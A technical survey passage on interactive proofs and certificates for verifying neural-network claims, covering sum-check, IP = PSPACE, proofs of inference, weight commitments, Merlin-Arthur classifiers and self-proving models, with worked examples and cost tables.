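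Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give a standard example. A prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

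The checker never receives a proof that the graphs are different, and allowing a small chance of error lets it run with very little computation.

### Counting failures with sum-check

The sum-check protocol applies this idea to counting. Suppose g(x) is 1 if a circuit fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and the prover claims to know the number of failures. The method requires a formula for g that can also be evaluated when the entries of x are numbers other than 0 and 1.

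In the four-neuron network, circuit {a} fails only on 001, so we can use g = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃. The prover correctly claims that g sums to 1 over the eight inputs. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 101 count as equal.

In each round, the prover leaves one variable X free, adds up g over the remaining 0/1 variables, and sends the resulting polynomial in X. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim. It then replaces X with a random number, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next claim.

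| Round | Prover's polynomial | Value at 0 + value at 1 | Random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − X | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | −4(1 − X) | −4 + 0 = −4 | 7 | 24 |
| 3 | 24X | 0 + 24 = 24 | 10 | 240 |

At the end, the checker evaluates g once, at the three random numbers, and gets (1 − 5)(1 − 7) × 10 = 240. This matches the last claim, so the checker accepts.

If the prover claims that there are no failures, its first polynomial must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 0, so it can't be the true polynomial, 1 − X. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the checker might pick. With any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. If the claim is still false after the last round, the checker detects this by evaluating g. The prover can therefore avoid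 detection only if the checker picks a number where the two lines agree in one of the three rounds, and the probability of that is at most 3/101.

In general, for v variables, a polynomial of degree at most d in each variable, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the probability of accepting a false count is at most

vd/p.

For 20 Boolean inputs and degree 2, the costs are as follows:

| | Counting alone | Prover | Checker |
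|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of g | 1,048,576 | About 3.1 million | 1 |
| Rounds | – | 20 | 20 |
| Numbers sent by the prover | – | 60 | – |

The prover sends three numbers per round, enough to determine a polynomial of degree 2. To get them, it evaluates g at three values of the free variable for every combination of the remaining variables. That takes about 1.6 million evaluations in the first round, and the number halves with each round after that. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability of error is at most 40/p, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

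If the claimed count is zero, the checker has confirmed a claim about every possible input with a single evaluation. But the prover's work doubles with each added input variable. With 100 variables, the checker would need 100 rounds and the prover more than 10³⁰ evaluations.

### Turning a network into a polynomial

The largest practical difficulty is finding a suitable g with a formula that the checker can evaluate quickly. Every function of 0/1 inputs agrees with exactly one polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1. But the general method that ZKProof (2020) describes for evaluating that polynomial at a random point takes about 2ⁿ steps for n inputs, which is too slow.

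Logical operations translate easily into polynomials. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "p and q" becomes pq, and "p or q" becomes p + q − pq. But multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so the degree can double at every layer and reach 1,024 after ten layers. The error bound and the length of the prover's messages grow with the degree.

ReLU is harder to translate, because no low-degree polynomial separates positive from negative numbers in arithmetic modulo a large prime. One can write each neuron's sum in binary and treat every bit as a variable. With 300 neurons and 16 bits each, this adds 4,800 variables to the original 20. Each new variable adds a round and doubles the work of a prover that goes through every combination.

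Couillard and colleagues control the degree without adding variables. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, they can lower every exponent to 1 without changing the polynomial's value on any input of 0s and 1s. The protocol works back through the formula one operation at a time and checks each reduction with a random number. For a formula with n variables and |φ| operations, the total error is at most 4n|φ|/p.

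### IP = PSPACE and the prover's cost

IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker can check a claim by questioning a prover. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved in 1992 that the two classes are the same, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts.

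At least for networks with binary inputs, every question about circuits in the earlier tables can be answered in polynomial memory, because a computer can go through all circuits and inputs one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. Every problem solvable in polynomial memory has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker, so even the claim "no circuit with at most k neurons matches the network on every input" has one.

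However, the theorem doesn't limit the prover's work. In the standard proof, the honest prover goes through a complete truth table. Someone still has to solve the hard problem, and the protocol only lets others check the answer without repeating that work.

Couillard and colleagues made the prover more practical by using binary decision diagrams, which store a logical function compactly by merging identical branches of a decision tree. They found that a solver using these diagrams already computes nearly everything the prover needs, so certification increases the running time by only a constant factor.

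Czerner and colleagues built on this in iSMC, a tool that checks whether a system with Boolean variables satisfies a specification. They gave the prover up to 15 minutes per problem.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Checker's time | At most 3.6 seconds |
| Prover's time | 1 to 2.8 times the solver's time |
| Solver's speed | On average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, a standard tool without certificates |
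| Probability of accepting a false result | At most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷ |

These results are encouraging for logical systems, but they don't show that the method would work for neural networks. Decision diagrams can become exponentially large, and they may not compactly represent the large amount of arithmetic in a network.

### Provers that only run the computation

The prover's work is manageable if the claim concerns a computation that someone can carry out in practice. *Delegating Computation (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017)* gives a protocol for this case, with provers it calls "muggles" because they need no magical computing power.

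The protocol suits computations arranged in layers of simple operations, such as a forward pass. It works as follows:

1. The prover sends the output.
2. Both sides encode each layer's values as a low-degree polynomial. The checker picks a random point and asks about the output layer's polynomial there.
3. That value is a sum of terms involving the layer below, so sum-check reduces the claim to one about the polynomial of the layer below, at random points.
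4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the checker evaluates the polynomial itself.

The checker never computes the values in the middle layers. *Delegating Computation*, a handout on the paper by Mašková (2024), gives the running times for a computation with S operations, d layers and an input of length n. The prover's time is polynomial in S, and the checker's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. The layers must follow a pattern regular enough for a small program to describe. In one run, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, so it repeats the run to make an error less likely.

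Later work reduced the prover's overhead in protocols of this type to a constant or logarithmic factor (*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra*, 2014).

### What a proof of inference shows

A proof of inference uses such methods to show that a particular network produced a particular output on a particular input. Someone who buys answers from a large model could use one to confirm that the provider didn't substitute a smaller model.

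A proof that a network produces a given output doesn't show that an explanation of that output is true. A proof that the four-neuron network outputs 1 on input 111 is equally valid whether the prover attributes the output to a or to b. A proof can cover both a network and a circuit on the same input, but it then shows only that their outputs match on that input.

Proofs of inference could still reduce the computation the checker needs for sampling. In the earlier example, estimating a circuit's failure rate to within one percentage point took about 55,000 forward passes. The prover could run these passes and prove that the results are correct, but it would have to commit to the network and the circuit before the checker draws the test inputs. The conclusion would be as strong as that of an ordinary sampling test, except for a small additional chance of error.

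Most current systems use cryptography to keep the proof short. The prover first commits to its data, which means publishing a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different data. It then proves statements about the committed data. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, says that most of the prover's work is committing to data and proving that the data are well-formed. For a network, the data can include the bits needed to describe each ReLU. Sum-check helps to reduce both kinds of work.

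Strictly speaking, these systems produce arguments rather than proofs, because they are sound only against a prover without enough computing power to break the cryptography. The prover can also generate the checker's random questions by hashing its own earlier messages, and then publish a single document that anyone can check. This requires a further cryptographic assumption.

Arguments can also shorten the certificates that verification tools produce. The prover commits to a long certificate and proves that a standard checker would accept it. The user never reads the certificate, but the prover still has to find it and process all of it. A prover with enough time to write an exponentially long certificate may also have enough time to break the cryptography, unless the security level increases to match.

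Another way to check very long computations is to question two provers who can't communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes such a protocol for a computation of T steps. Apart from the time spent reading the input, the checker's time grows only as a power of log T. The protocol needs no cryptography, but the user must be sure that the provers are isolated.

### The cost of reading the weights

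A checker that has no prior information about a network has to read its weights. If it skipped half of them, a dishonest prover could change one of the skipped weights to make the network fail on some input, and the checker could not detect the change.

Having to read the weights removes most of the checker's benefit for a single forward pass. A simple feed-forward network uses each weight once, so reading the weights takes about as long as running the network. The checker saves work only when it can read the weights once and then check many inputs.

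A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Running it on 1,000 examples means multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the weights W and the inputs X, which takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. If the prover supplies the result Y, the checker can pick a random vector r and test whether W(Xr) = Yr. This takes three million multiplications and almost always exposes a wrong result. With only one example, computing the layer's output takes a million multiplications, so the checker can do it without the prover.

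This minimum is lower if a trusted party has already committed to the weights by reading them once and publishing a fingerprint of a polynomial that encodes them. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so a polynomial in 27 variables is enough, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, two sets of weights that differ in even one weight give the same value at a random point with probability at most 27/p, or about 10⁻¹⁷.

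The checker can therefore ask for the value at one random point, along with a short cryptographic proof that the value fits the fingerprint. In Mašková's statement of the theorem, if the checker can look up values of the encoded input, its running time depends only on the depth and the logarithm of the computation's size.

Making the commitment still requires reading the weights, but one reading can serve many later checks. The commitment also doesn't establish that the fingerprint belongs to the model in use, so somebody has to compare the two, or the provider has to supply a proof of inference with every output. Because these protocols use arithmetic modulo a prime, they usually work on a version of the network with rounded integer weights, which may behave slightly differently from the floating-point network in deployment.

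### Checking that no alternative is much better

Some claims about explanations are comparisons, such as the claim that no circuit of a given kind agrees with the model much more often than the proposed one. Testing the proposed circuit on samples estimates its error rate, but not the error rates of the alternatives.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for classifiers in general. A prover offers a classifier and claims that its error rate is within ε of the best in some class. The checker has its own labelled samples and may question the prover. With high probability, the checker must end up with a classifier that meets the claim if the prover is honest, and must not accept one that fails it, whatever the prover does. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the problem is easy, because the checker only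 has to confirm that the proposed one makes few. Otherwise, the checker also needs evidence that no classifier in the class beats the proposed one by more than ε.

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, summarises how many samples this takes. The results depend on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

| Task | Samples, up to constant factors | For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 |
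|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover, in general | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Checking, for certain specially chosen classes | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Checking, minimum for any class | √d/ε² | 10,000 |

In the protocol for the special classes, the prover sends a simplified description of the whole data distribution. The checker uses its samples to test whether the description is accurate, which takes far fewer samples than producing the description.

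Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes about as many samples as learning. Circuits in a language model may not belong to a class for which checking takes fewer. Shafer lists extensions up to 2025, including protocols for other statistical algorithms and for strategies in games.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

It is coNP-complete to check whether a set of input features guarantees a network's decision. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) instead train a classifier whose features come with a statistical guarantee.

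The classifier, Arthur, receives only a small part of each input, such as a few pixels. A program called Merlin selects parts that help Arthur find the right class, and an adversary called Morgana selects parts that might lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection and can answer "don't know".

Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from cheating by using a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands. Merlin could show Arthur the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Arthur would learn the code and classify every picture correctly, even though neither feature indicates the class. Arthur can't rely on this code when Morgana is in the game, because Morgana would show it the sky in a picture of a boat and Arthur would answer "island".

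The guarantee concerns precision. For a selected feature, this is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the largest share of inputs in either class that Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's help, and ε_s the largest share on which Morgana makes it choose the wrong class. The average precision is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

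Here B is the ratio between the sizes of the two classes, and α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use. The quantity κ measures whether features concentrated in a few inputs in one class are spread over many inputs in the other.

An example with κ = 6 shows why κ matters. In class 1, six pictures each show one fruit, and a seventh shows all six fish. In class 2, six pictures each show one fish, and a seventh shows all six fruits. Each fruit and fish appears once in each class, so no single feature indicates the class. Yet the rule "fruit means class 1, fish means class 2" classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can exploit it only on the other two.

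If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally large and α is 1, the bound changes with κ as follows:

| κ | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 100 | 11% |

Anyone can estimate the two error rates on a test set, but there is no practical way to measure κ for a complex dataset. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α are small. On pairs of handwritten digits, the bound they computed under this assumption was always below the measured precision. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels and much lower when Merlin could show only a few.

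They also tested whether explanations could hide the reason for a biased classifier's decisions. They trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled the sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the sex. With a higher penalty, Merlin stopped showing it, accuracy fell to 45%, and the classifier no longer discriminated by sex.

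This is useful for auditing decisions if the auditor's Morgana is at least as capable as the company's Merlin. The guarantee is weaker than an interactive proof's, which holds against every prover. The method also requires a classifier trained for this purpose and doesn't explain how an existing network works inside.

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to convince a fixed checker that each of its answers is correct. They call a model β-self-proving if it convinces the checker with probability at least β on a random input from a given distribution. If the checker accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right on such an input with probability at least β − s.

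The probability β is an average over inputs, so the model may fail to prove its answer to a particular question. But the limit s holds for every input and every prover, including one designed to deceive.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide this sum, so none is larger than 6. No proof of this form exists for a wrong answer, so s is zero.

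The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof | Rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Imitation, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
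| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

Any answer the checker accepts is certain to be right, but most of the answers it rejects are also right. Including intermediate steps in training helped far more than training with rewards, which took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training by imitation.

Amit and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, imitation works with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. One condition is that the probability of reproducing an accepted proof is a concave function of the model's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks in general. Each task requires its own training and checker.

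In principle, one could train a model to write explanations in the same way. A checker for "this circuit matches the network on this input" needs only two runs. A checker for a claim about a whole region could read a certificate from a verification tool. But nobody has written a program that decides whether "this neuron detects sarcasm" is correct, and the method works only once someone has turned the explanation into an exact claim.

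Rewarding models for answers that a program accepts has since become a common training method. The reward provides the same guarantee only if someone has proved that the program rejects wrong answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains the checker, so it can handle tasks for which no one can write a checker by hand. The paper acknowledges that compact proofs, which use the model's weights, give stronger guarantees but don't yet scale to the same problems.

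People can also act as checkers, but they make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a language model about its answer. An earlier version of the theory assumed an ideal checker and independent rounds, while the new version allows for human error. This is closer to how people use language models, but the bound on false acceptance then depends on how reliably the person carries out each check.

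### Claims, certificates and costs

The table lists what each method requires. Costs leave out constant factors unless a number appears.

| Claim | Certificate | Checker's cost | Prover's cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input makes the network do this | The input | One forward pass | A search, exponential in the worst case | None |
| No input in this region does this | A search tree with a contradiction in each leaf | About one forward pass per leaf | A search, exponential in the worst case | None |
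| Exactly m of the 2ⁿ inputs fail | Answers in sum-check | n rounds and one evaluation | About 3 × 2ⁿ evaluations for degree 2 | A low-degree formula and unpredictable questions |
| No circuit with at most k neurons matches on every input | Answers in an interactive proof | Polynomial | Possibly exponential | Binary inputs and unpredictable questions |
| The network gives this output on this input | Answers about each layer | Reading the weights, plus a little work per layer | The forward pass times a constant or logarithmic factor | A regular layered computation and unpredictable questions |
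| The same, for committed weights | A short argument | Grows with the depth and the logarithm of the size | The forward pass, plus commitments and proof | Secure cryptography and a fingerprint of the right model |
| No classifier in this class is better by more than ε | A description of the data, for some classes | At least √d/ε² samples | Learning the description | Samples from the distribution of interest |
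| The selected features indicate the class | The features, plus two measured error rates | Runs on a test set | Training Merlin and Arthur | Small κ, and a Morgana about as capable as Merlin |
| This answer is correct | A proof written by the model | One run of the task's checker | Training once, then a longer output per answer | A checker proved sound for the task |
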